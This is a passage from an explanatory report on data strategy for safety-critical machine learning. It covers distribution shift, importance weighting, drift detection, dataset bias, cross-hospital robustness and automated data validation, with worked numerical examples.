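# Data strategy for safe machine learning: collecting, selecting, preparing and monitoring data

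## How data determine what a learned component does

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program fits an adjustable formula to examples, instead of a programmer writing rules. Engineers use it for tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as finding the people in a street scene or judging from an X-ray whether a heart is enlarged. The result usually becomes part of a larger system, such as a car, an aircraft or a hospital's reading room. A learned component is a part of such a system whose behaviour came from examples. Data strategy covers the choices people make about those examples and about what to check once the component is in use.

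These are safety choices because the examples serve as a specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that learned components are fit for safety-critical use, describes the data as encoding the requirements that developers want the model to embody. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a machine-learning model as a function with parameters, which are numbers set during training. In supervised learning, the common case, each example comes with a label, the correct answer. The training program runs an example through the function, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The procedure has no separate rule about pedestrians or darkness, so if the examples include nobody walking at night, nothing penalises the function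 for missing such people, and its behaviour towards them is a by-product of whatever it learned from the daytime examples. A reviewer can notice that a written rule omits a case, but cannot see the omission in a list of a few million parameters.

### Training, validation, test and runtime data

Developers divide their data by use. Training data determine the model's parameters. Developers use validation data to make the choices that training leaves open, such as how large to make the model, when to stop training and which candidate to keep. They hold back test data to estimate how well the finished component performs. Runtime data are the inputs that arrive once the component is in use. They have no labels, so mistakes on them go uncounted unless someone checks for them. The EU's AI Act, in the May 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, makes the same division but calls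 runtime data "input data".

Developers keep training, validation and test data separate because error estimates tend to be too low on data used to build or choose a model. A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training labels, including the mistakes. Validation data also become biased, but more slowly. Suppose fifty candidate models all have a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a thousand validation images, the luckiest model will have a measured error rate of about 3.5%, and the developers will choose it. Test data avoid this bias only while they play no part in building or choosing the model. Engineers use the term leakage when information from the test data gets into training.

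Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask for an extra data set, which they call verification data. The people who gather it look for realistic inputs that make the model fail, and they keep the set hidden from the developers. Otherwise, a developer who saw a failing image could add it to the training data and produce a model that handles that image but still fails on others of the same kind.

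The term "validation" causes confusion between professions. Machine-learning developers use it to mean repeatedly checking a model during training in order to tune it, while software and safety engineers use it to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets the needs of its intended users. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model is "validated" when no safety engineer has assessed it.

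### What a test score estimates

Start with a loss, a number for how bad one output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. That is often too simple for safety: as Hawkins and colleagues point out, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph matters more than misreading it as 30, and a loss can weight the two differently. Next comes a distribution, P, which gives the probability of each combination of an input x and its correct answer y. The expected error of a component f under P is

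R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

where E_P stands for the average over all the combinations, weighted by their probabilities under P. With the simple loss, R_P(f) is the chance that f gets the next example from P wrong.

Nobody can compute the expected loss R_P(f), or R for short, exactly, because that would require every possible input. A test estimates it by averaging the loss over n held-back examples. If those examples are drawn independently from P, the average is right in expectation and typically deviates from the true value by √(R(1 − R)/n). For an error rate of 1% and 10,000 test images, that is about 0.1 percentage points.

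If the runtime data follow another distribution, Q, the quantity that matters for safety is R_Q(f), but the calculation does not involve Q. A larger test set drawn from P estimates R_P(f) more precisely but does not bring R_P(f) any closer to R_Q(f). The two might agree by chance, but there is reason to expect agreement only if the distributions match. EASA defines generalisation as performing well on unseen data and specifies that these data come from the same distribution as the training set. It also warns that data from a different time, place or set of conditions are likely to fall outside that distribution. The mismatch between P and Q is called distribution shift, and statisticians distinguish several kinds.

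A common check compares a component's performance on training and test data. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* treats a component as robust if it performs about as well on both. This detects a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one whose training and test data omit the same conditions. A component trained and tested only on images from sunny afternoons would pass easily, which is why the same guidance separately requires training data to represent the operating environment and cover its scenarios.

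### How an average hides a hazard

A pedestrian detector might be right on 99.4% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and be tested on 10,000 images, of which 2% were taken at night.

| | Test images | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,800 | 9,741 | 59 | 99.4% |
| Night | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,901 | 99 | 99.0% |

The overall score of 99% correctly estimates the detector's expected accuracy in a car that does 2% of its driving at night. In a car that does half its driving at night, the same detector is wrong 0.5 × 0.6% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.3% of the time, about ten times the error rate in testing. Distribution shift causes this increase in error.

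Even if 2% were exactly the right share of night images, the overall score of 99% would still hide the fact that an image taken at night is 33 times as likely to produce an error as one taken by day. A team told to raise the overall score could eliminate every daytime error and reach 99.6% without improving the detection of pedestrians at night. The night error rate is also less certain than the daytime rate because it is based on only 200 images, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 14% to 26%.

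One remedy is to report error separately for each condition. If r_day and r_night are the error rates for day and night, the expected error for any mix of driving is q_day × r_day + q_night × r_night, where q_day and q_night are the shares of day and night driving in use. This holds as long as the night images in the test resemble night conditions on the road, and it only helps with conditions that the testers chose to separate.

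The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the share of pedestrians that two detectors missed in night images from a European street dataset, averaged over several settings of the detector's sensitivity. The detectors missed 20% and 19% when trained on daytime images, and 14% and 16% when trained on real night images. Better-matched data removed some of the misses but left most of them, presumably because people are harder to see in the dark. Data strategy can reduce such misses, but these results give no reason to think it can eliminate them.

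For the related task of predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross, even the size of the gap is largely unknown. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, examined two widely used datasets and found 3 night clips among the 347 in JAAD and none in PIE. One recent model is 89% accurate on JAAD and 93% accurate on PIE, but the JAAD figure gives almost no information about night driving and the PIE figure gives none.

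In a medical example, the weak spots were harder to name in advance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 87%, but its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it caught, was only 47%. Accuracy was high because most of the images show no enlarged heart. The published rates imply that a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 85%. Sensitivity barely differed by sex, at 48% for men and 46% for women. The researchers then used an algorithm to group the images by how the model and a second, general-purpose network represented them. Across the resulting 15 groups, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. The 10% figure is rough, with a margin of ten points either way. That group was largely men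 with a high body-mass index, and the model's accuracy on it was 89%, above the average. In the group at 98%, the model labelled nearly every heart as enlarged, including healthy ones.

Data can contain unrecognised subsets on which a model does worse. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

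### From a fault in the data to harm

Safety engineers start with the harm. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian without braking. A safety requirement is something the design must achieve to keep the risk from that hazard acceptable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions. They then turn this into requirements a developer can test, such as that the box drawn around a person be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain that person.

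Such requirements hold within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, which can include places, weather, speeds and times of day. A runtime monitor watches the component during use and raises an alarm or rejects an output when something looks wrong. In their guidance *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson list four things to watch: the inputs, the surrounding environment, the model's internal state and its outputs.

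People influence what a learned component does through four decisions about data: what to collect, what to select from it, how to prepare it, and what to monitor afterwards. Each can go wrong differently. For example, the PIE dataset was collected only by day, so it doesn't determine how a detector trained on it will behave at night.

Selection can remove the very cases that data were collected to cover. Takken and You set out to fill the gap in night-time data with about six hours and 40 minutes of footage from six cities, then cut it to about 70 minutes in which pedestrians are clearly visible. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it probably leaves out many of the people a car is most likely to hit. A detector trained on such a selection could miss these people on the road, and a good score on it would not show that the detector can find them.

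Preparation includes labelling, and a component learns from wrong labels just as it does from correct ones. If annotators skip people half hidden behind parked vans, training will push the detector towards treating such people as background. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

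Monitoring fails when it doesn't check for the relevant danger. A monitor that only checks whether pixel values are in the permitted range will accept a night image, so the driver gets no warning.

Whether any of these faults injures someone depends on the system around the model. The daytime detector causes a collision only if the car is out at night, the detector misses a person, no other sensor detects them, and the driver fails to brake. A manufacturer can prevent the collision by ruling out any one of these conditions, for example by limiting the car to daylight, which requires a reliable way to detect dusk. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. They also think it is typically unreasonable to expect learned components to be as reliable as conventional ones, so the surrounding system has to tolerate an occasional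 wrong output.

How much tolerance that provides depends on whether failures coincide. A camera photographs the same pedestrian many times. If the component had an independent 20% chance of missing the pedestrian in each night image, it would miss five times in a row in about one in 3,000 sequences. But a dark coat on an unlit road is just as dark in the next frame, so the true figure could be far closer to one in five. A second camera would have the same weakness, but radar would not, because it does not need light. A human supervisor is a less certain safeguard than either, because people who work alongside an automated system tend to trust it too much. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to account for that tendency when they decide how much safety the learned component itself must provide.

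## From 2000: Statisticians describe the gap between training data and use

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that training data and runtime data come from the same distribution, so that P and Q are equal. Training that lowers the average loss on the examples should then also lower the expected loss in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) surveys why the assumption fails. Developers may collect an unrepresentative sample, for example by throwing out handwritten characters that are too unclear to read. The world may change after training, as electricity demand does when the climate changes or people adopt renewable energy. An input may also belong to a class missing from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

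Econometricians had studied unrepresentative samples since the 1970s. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift, one kind of mismatch between training data and use, and machine-learning researchers later adopted his formulation.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of an input x together with its correct answer y can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

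Here P(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the answer. The name for each kind of shift depends on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. If a delivery company moves its vans from day to night work, their pedestrian detector will receive many more dark images, but the schedule does not affect whether a given image contains a pedestrian.

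In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a model catches 80% of enlarged hearts on X-rays and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Enlarged hearts look the same in a heart clinic as in a screening programme, and so do healthy ones, so these rates hold in both places. If 30% of the clinic's patients have the condition, 77% of the model's flags there are right. If 3% of the people screened have it, only 20% of the flags are right.

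In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. If a health authority lowers the blood pressure that counts as hypertension, some readings that were correctly labelled "normal" now have the wrong label. Tamang and colleagues call this "semantic shift" and use the term for new classes too, such as the fox.

A new hospital can bring all of these at once, with a different scanner, sicker patients and doctors who use different criteria for diagnoses. Separating them still helps, because they require different data. Unlabelled runtime inputs are enough to detect a change in P(x). But P(y|x) can change while the inputs look exactly as before, so detecting concept shift requires new labels or outside knowledge, such as news of the changed guideline.

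### Importance weighting

If developers know how the mix of inputs will differ in use, they can correct for it. The expected loss under Q is a sum over all combinations of input and answer, and multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) turns it into an average under P:

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) × loss = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × loss = E_P[w × loss]

The weight w is the ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y). Under covariate shift, P(y|x) cancels, which leaves w = Q(x)/P(x). Under label shift, P(x|y) cancels, which leaves w = Q(y)/P(y). Statisticians call the method importance weighting. An example counts for more if its kind is more common in use than in training, and less if it is rarer.

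| | Share in training | Share in use | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 1% |
| Night | 10% | 40% | 4 | 10% |

With the training mix, the expected error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. With the mix in use, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. Weighting the training data gives the same error as the mix in use: 0.9 × 0.67 × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 10% = 4.6%.

The correction reduces precision because the estimate now depends heavily on a few night images. With 10,000 test images, the weighted estimate typically deviates from the true value by about 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for images collected in the right proportions. Matching that precision by weighting would take nearly four times as many images. Developers also need to know the weights. For two conditions they can count hours of driving, but nobody can specify the probability of a particular photograph.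 One workaround is to train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from runtime inputs and convert its output into a ratio.

Shimodaira's own interest was in fitting models, where weighting is not always worthwhile. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of Columbia University course notes, explains why. Suppose some setting of the parameters reproduces the true P(y|x) exactly, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. That setting has the lowest expected loss at every x, so it is best for any mix of inputs and weighting is unnecessary. When no setting fits everywhere, as when fitting a straight line to a curve, the weights determine where the larger errors fall.

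Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is absent from the data. If the training set has no night images, P(x) is zero for all of them and the weight would be 0.4 divided by 0. In practice the calculation leaves night out. Day images then make up the whole set, so their weight is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, and the weighted estimate is 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%. If the component is still wrong on 10% of night images, its true error in use is 4.6%. Having very few night images is almost as bad. If 0.1% of the images show night, each has a weight of 400, and in a test of 10,000 images a single mistake on one of the ten night images raises the estimated error by four percentage points.

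### Detecting change while a component is in use

Weighting needs an estimate of how the data will differ. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) deals with changes that nobody has predicted, using a detector that monitors the component's error rate.

1. The component predicts the answer for example number i, and then the true answer arrives.
2. The detector updates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
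3. If p_i + s_i is the lowest value yet, the detector stores the two numbers as p_min and s_min.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, the detector gives a warning, and the system starts saving examples.
5. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, the detector declares drift, and the system trains a new model on the examples since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

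A learner's error rate should fall or level off while the distribution stays the same, so a significant rise suggests a change. For a component with a 5% error rate over its first 1,000 examples, the warning comes at 6.4% and the alarm at 7.1%. If the true error rate then doubles to 10%, the detector will typically warn after about 160 more examples and declare drift after about 400. After 100,000 examples without drift, the same doubling would take about 2,800 examples to detect, because the new mistakes are averaged with a much longer record of low error. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, reduces this delay by keeping a window of recent results and dropping the older part whenever its average differs from the newer part's by more than chance would explain.

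Gama and colleagues tested their detector on Australian electricity prices, predicting whether the price would be above or below its recent average. A decision tree trained on all the past data was wrong 18.7% of the time on the final day. One trained only on the data the detector selected was wrong 10.4% of the time, matching the best result from a search over 134 possible starting points. On census data from a single point in time, where there should be no drift, the detector never raised an alarm. This is encouraging, but it is only one dataset, and a detector that checks after every example has many chances to raise a false alarm.

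The method needs true labels because p_i is a count of mistakes. In an electricity market, these labels arrive without extra work because the price soon becomes known. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian usually gets no such label, and a hospital may wait months for a biopsy or never do one. Methods that track performance with few labels came later.

### Dataset bias

In 2011, Torralba and Efros showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that datasets differed greatly even though they were all supposed to represent the same visual world. They trained a separate car classifier on each of six image collections then in use, with 500 images of cars and 2,000 without, and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them. The mean score was 53.4% when a classifier was tested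 on the collection it was trained on and 27.5% when it was tested on the others.

The drop varied greatly. When tested on other collections, classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC fell from 35.2% to 32.6%, and those trained on Caltech-101, which is strongly biased towards side views of cars, fell from 96.9% to 26.7%. Some of this variation reflects how hard each collection is. "Person" classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), because two of the others were easy.

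A second experiment avoided that problem. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to guess which of 12 collections an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Even with images cropped to show only a car, a classifier identified the source among five collections 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They suggested four causes:

- selection bias, because collectors prefer certain kinds of image;
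- capture bias, because photographers take similar pictures of the same thing (nearly every mug in an image search had its handle on the right);
- label bias, because annotators disagree about where categories begin and end;
- negative set bias, because the images without the object do not represent the rest of the world.

They also found that, for detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, one training example from another collection, LabelMe, was as useful as about 0.26 of a PASCAL example. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 examples from LabelMe. They judged using such datasets to train systems for the real world to be "better than nothing, but not by much".

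Torralba and Efros accepted that the weak algorithms of 2011 were partly to blame. But they argued that if a dataset shows only the backs of racing cars, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

### Building the same test set twice

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to eliminate the mismatch. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare classifiers. The team built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same instructions to paid workers. Across a wide range of models, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The model that did best on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

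Chance could not explain this, since the margin of error was about one point. Another possible explanation was that researchers had overused the old test set by keeping models that happened to suit its images, a mild form of leakage. Later models should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained about 1.1 points on the new test set for each point on the old one. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a penalty from overuse that was the same for every model, but they concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

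The most likely reason was how the team chose images. Several workers looked at each candidate and selected it if they thought it showed the named object. When the team used images that 73% of workers selected on average, close to the 71% for the original test set, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original. With images that 93% selected, it was 2 points higher. The labels were correct in both cases, so the 14-point difference came from a detail of the selection rule.

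Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new images matched the old ones less closely than it seemed. Each selection rate was noisy because it came from a small number of workers, and matching on noisy rates biases the result. After they measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. This further weakens the case for hidden overuse of the test set, but the models still made those extra mistakes on correctly labelled photographs.

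The models ranked in almost the same order on both test sets. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 34 language models, whose accuracy changed when researchers paraphrased the questions but whose ranking largely did not. A stable ranking helps someone choosing between models, but it is less useful to a safety engineer, who has to show that an error rate is below a fixed limit.

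### Shifts between hospitals, cameras and users

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as a move to a new hospital. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, and distinguish two problems. In subpopulation shift, all the test domains also appear in training, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training, so importance weights cannot help.

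| Task | What differs in the test | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | New cameras | F1 score | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Wheat heads in field photos | New places and times | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
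| Code completion | New code repositories | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Koh and colleagues measured the "without shift" column differently for wheat and tumours. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse there even if it had been trained on data from those regions. For wheat, they therefore made the fair comparison, with a model that had seen data from the test region. For tumours, they compared performance on the training hospitals with performance on the new one, so part of that 23-point gap could come from harder slides.

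They also tried three training methods meant to cope with shift. On tumours, all three were less accurate than ordinary training, at 59.5% to 68.4%. The clearest success was on toxic comments, where a method that minimises the loss on the worst-off group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. This fits the distinction between the two problems, because the training data included all the groups. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) similarly reports that techniques that protected models against artificial distortions gave little or no consistent benefit on real changes in the data.

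Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops for WILDS, so these drops are not typical of all shifts. They also list datasets where a real shift did not appreciably reduce performance, including some for recognizing objects from cars in different locations. A difference between P and Q is therefore a reason to measure performance again, but it does not establish that performance has fallen.

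### Current large models

The models in WILDS were smaller than today's and were trained on far less data. Training data drawn from much of the web include many conditions that used to be unfamiliar, though this doesn't show how much broader data reduce the loss of accuracy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blur and noise, once standard tests of unfamiliar input, are common in web images. They invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was much lower than on the older distortions. Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, so some of the loss comes from images that are hard for anyone.

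Changes in writing style do less damage. *aiXamine* (2026) reports average accuracies of 91.6% for Gemini 3 and 89.5% for GPT-5 on text that had words altered or was rewritten in styles such as Shakespeare's. Accuracy can fall more on unfamiliar images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 86.7% on familiar images but 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of unfamiliar ones.

It is hard to establish what counts as unfamiliar to the newest language models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares accuracy on puzzles by the date people posted them. Some models did worse on the latest 56 puzzles. Having seen the older puzzles in training might explain some of these drops, but not those of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose training data extend past the dates of the latest puzzles. The latest puzzles may be harder.

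Adapting a large model to a narrow dataset can bring back the gap between training data and use. In *WildIng* (2026), the general image model CLIP identified animals in camera-trap photos from one region with 39.1% accuracy. After researchers added a component tuned on photos from another region, the Serengeti, accuracy on photos from the first region fell to 27.5%.

The evidence from medicine is the most worrying for safety. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 large models that turn tissue images into numerical features, which others use to build diagnostic tools. It used images from Camelyon, the source of the tumour data in WILDS. From the features alone, a simple classifier could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy and identify the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. The features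 reveal the hospital because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. If one hospital sends mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a diagnostic tool can learn to recognise the stain instead of the disease.

Grisi and colleagues then checked whether each image's features were closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals or to the other kind of tissue from the same hospital. The share of images that were closer to the other tissue from the same hospital ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. The test measures features rather than diagnoses, but classifiers built on models that did better on it also lost less accuracy. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traces actual mistakes in classifying cancers to images of other cancers from the same hospital. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the features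 helps only partly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which accuracy still dropped from one hospital to another after researchers had done both.

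## From 2014: Companies automate data checks and researchers audit labels and test sets

A company's own software can also create a gap between training data and runtime data. Large internet companies met this problem early because they retrain some models daily on data that many other programs produce. Any of those programs can change without the model's developers knowing.

### Changes that raise no error

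Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but add maintenance work later. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned in a Google workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, that machine learning components accumulate this debt very easily. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) traced much of it to data.

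One of their examples is an input signal that is miscalibrated while the model learns from it. The model adapts to the fault, so its predictions get worse when another team corrects the signal. Suppose a distance sensor reads 10% short and reports 45 metres for a pedestrian who is 50 metres away. A model trained on those readings learns to scale them up by a ninth. Once the supplier fixes the sensor, it reports 50 metres. The model turns that into 55.6 metres, and the car brakes late. No program reports an error, because 50 is a valid number in the right field.

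A change in one input can alter how much the model should rely on every other input, because training adjusts all the parameters together. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also describe a shop that keeps both old and new product numbers in its data during a changeover. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products when, a year later, someone deletes the code that supplies them.

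They suggest freezing a copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new version, but the frozen copy goes out of date. They also suggest retraining the model with one input left out at a time to find inputs that add nothing, but this takes one training run per input.

Data faults still degrade models unnoticed. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe, one of whom recalled a change to a database query that worsened a model's results and could have cost "close to millions of euros". The developers had deliberately left the operations team out of their decisions to save time. Developers usually build prototypes in notebooks, which run code piece by piece and show each result, so they see the data at every step. Shome and colleagues think such faults become more likely when a prototype goes into service, because an automated pipeline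 then runs the same steps without anyone watching.

### Schemas and batch checks

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, described the checks that Google built to replace that person. They centre on a schema, a written description of what each field in the data should contain. For a fleet of cars, part of one might look like this:

| Field | Type | Present in | Permitted values |
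|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | Number | Every record | 0 to 250 |
| Light | Text | Every record | Day, night |
| Rain (mm per hour) | Number | At least 95% of records | 0 or more |

The system works as follows.

1. It computes statistics for each new batch of data, such as how often a field is missing and which values occur.
2. It compares them with the schema. The system drafts the first version of the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it and store it alongside their code.
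3. If something doesn't match, it sends an alert that names the field and suggests a change to the schema. An engineer decides whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date, for example because a new camera also reports "dusk".
4. It compares training data with serving data, which is what engineers at these companies call runtime data. It looks up the same record in both and checks that the fields agree, and it also compares the distributions of whole batches.
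5. It generates random records that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them. A crash exposes an assumption that nobody wrote down. Code that takes the logarithm of rainfall, for instance, will fail on a dry day.

Comparing distributions catches faults that a schema allows. If an update makes the cars report speed in metres per second, motorway driving shows up as about 30, which is within the permitted range, but typical values fall to 28% of the previous day's.

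For fields with categories, the system measures the distance between two batches as the largest change in any one value's share. If the mix of day and night driving goes from 90/10 to 60/40, the distance is 0.3. An engineer can set a limit on this distance, such as one percentage point, rather than use a significance test, which would raise too many alerts on large batches. With a million records in each batch, a rise in the share of night driving from 10% to 10.2% is nearly five standard errors, though a change that small hardly matters.

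Google caught one fault in its app store, where some features (the individual inputs to a model) were always present in the training data but missing from the logs of what the model received in use. Fixing this increased app installations from the store's main page by 2%. Nobody had noticed the problem because the model had kept producing recommendations.

### Too many alerts

Meta had schema checks too, but corrupted data still harmed its models. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) explains that testing a retrained model before release doesn't solve this. The held-back examples come from the same days as the training examples, so they probably contain the same fault, and a model that has learned the fault passes the test.

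Meta initially alerted engineers whenever the share of records containing a feature dropped by more than 30%. This caused so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Much of the problem was due to the number of features. With 20,000 features and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per feature per day, a team would get 20 false alarms a day.

Shankar and colleagues built a replacement called GATE. It computes six statistics for each feature, such as the share of missing values and the mean, and converts them into deviations from the recent norm. It averages the deviations within groups of correlated features and compares the result with the most similar past days, so it doesn't flag an ordinary Saturday just because it differs from Friday. On two months of Instagram data, with the methods set to catch at least 90% of real failures, the share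 of GATE's alerts that were real was on average 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method. The gain was smaller in the month with more failures. GATE also helped engineers investigate a drop in a model's performance that had puzzled them for days. Most of the model's 10,000 features looked odd, but the oddest group mostly concerned audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

Checking how a program uses the data can also reduce false alarms, since a fault in a column the program never reads is harmless. In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) use a language model to read the program's code and write checks for what that code assumes. They added errors to five datasets and ran 60 programs on the corrupted data, which gave 827 cases where the program still worked properly and 673 where it did not. They compared their system with Amazon's Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source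 version of Google's system.

| System | False alarms on harmless data | Harmful data missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 84% | 17% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 57% | 32% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 14% | 45% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-4.1 | 41% | 18% |

Chen and colleagues rank the GPT-5 version first on a score that combines missed harmful data and false alarms, but it let through nearly half of the harmful data. The GPT-4.1 version looks better for a safety engineer because it missed about as much as Deequ did, with half the false alarms. The data errors were artificial and a language model wrote the programs, so the rates could be quite different on a company's own data.

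An alert also has to trigger some action. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues about checks that stop the pipeline until someone has fixed the data. If checks stop the pipeline too readily, though, the old model stays in service and goes stale.

### The population stability index

Banks had been comparing distributions for longer. They build a credit-scoring model on past customers and then need to know whether today's applicants are still similar. As *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) explains, the usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the sample used for development with a more recent one. The analyst divides the records into groups and computes

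PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

where p_i is group i's share of the old sample and q_i is its share of the new one. If the mix of day and night driving moves from 90/10 to 60/40, the index is

(0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6/0.9) + (0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

By a common rule of thumb, an index of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports criticism of this rule for ignoring the number of records and groups, which affect how large an index chance can produce. With 100 records in each sample and ten equal groups, chance alone produces an index above 0.25 in roughly one comparison in five. With a million records in each sample and only two groups, even an index of 0.00001 would be statistically significant.

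The index does not measure whether a change is harmful. In the earlier weighting example, the same move raised the error rate from 1.9% to 4.6% because the component did worse at night. The reverse move, from 60/40 to 90/10, would lower that component's error rate, but the index would still be 0.54. If a component were equally accurate by day and by night, neither move would change its error rate, and the index would again be 0.54.

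A low index can also be misleading. The index is zero if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, or if the analyst groups the images by something that hasn't changed, such as the day of the week. If the old sample had no night images, the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually avoid this by merging groups or adding a small number, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice in the most worrying case, when a new kind of image appears.

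### Training-serving skew

The steps that turn raw data into a model's inputs are often written twice, once in the training code and once in the software that runs the finished model. Training-serving skew is any difference between the two. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured its effect at Meta on a model that helps choose videos for Instagram Reels. The model describes each video by a list of numbers. It computed these numbers afresh in training, but in use it looked them up in a store that another process had filled, sometimes hours earlier. The store took its facts about each video from a different database and lacked some new videos.

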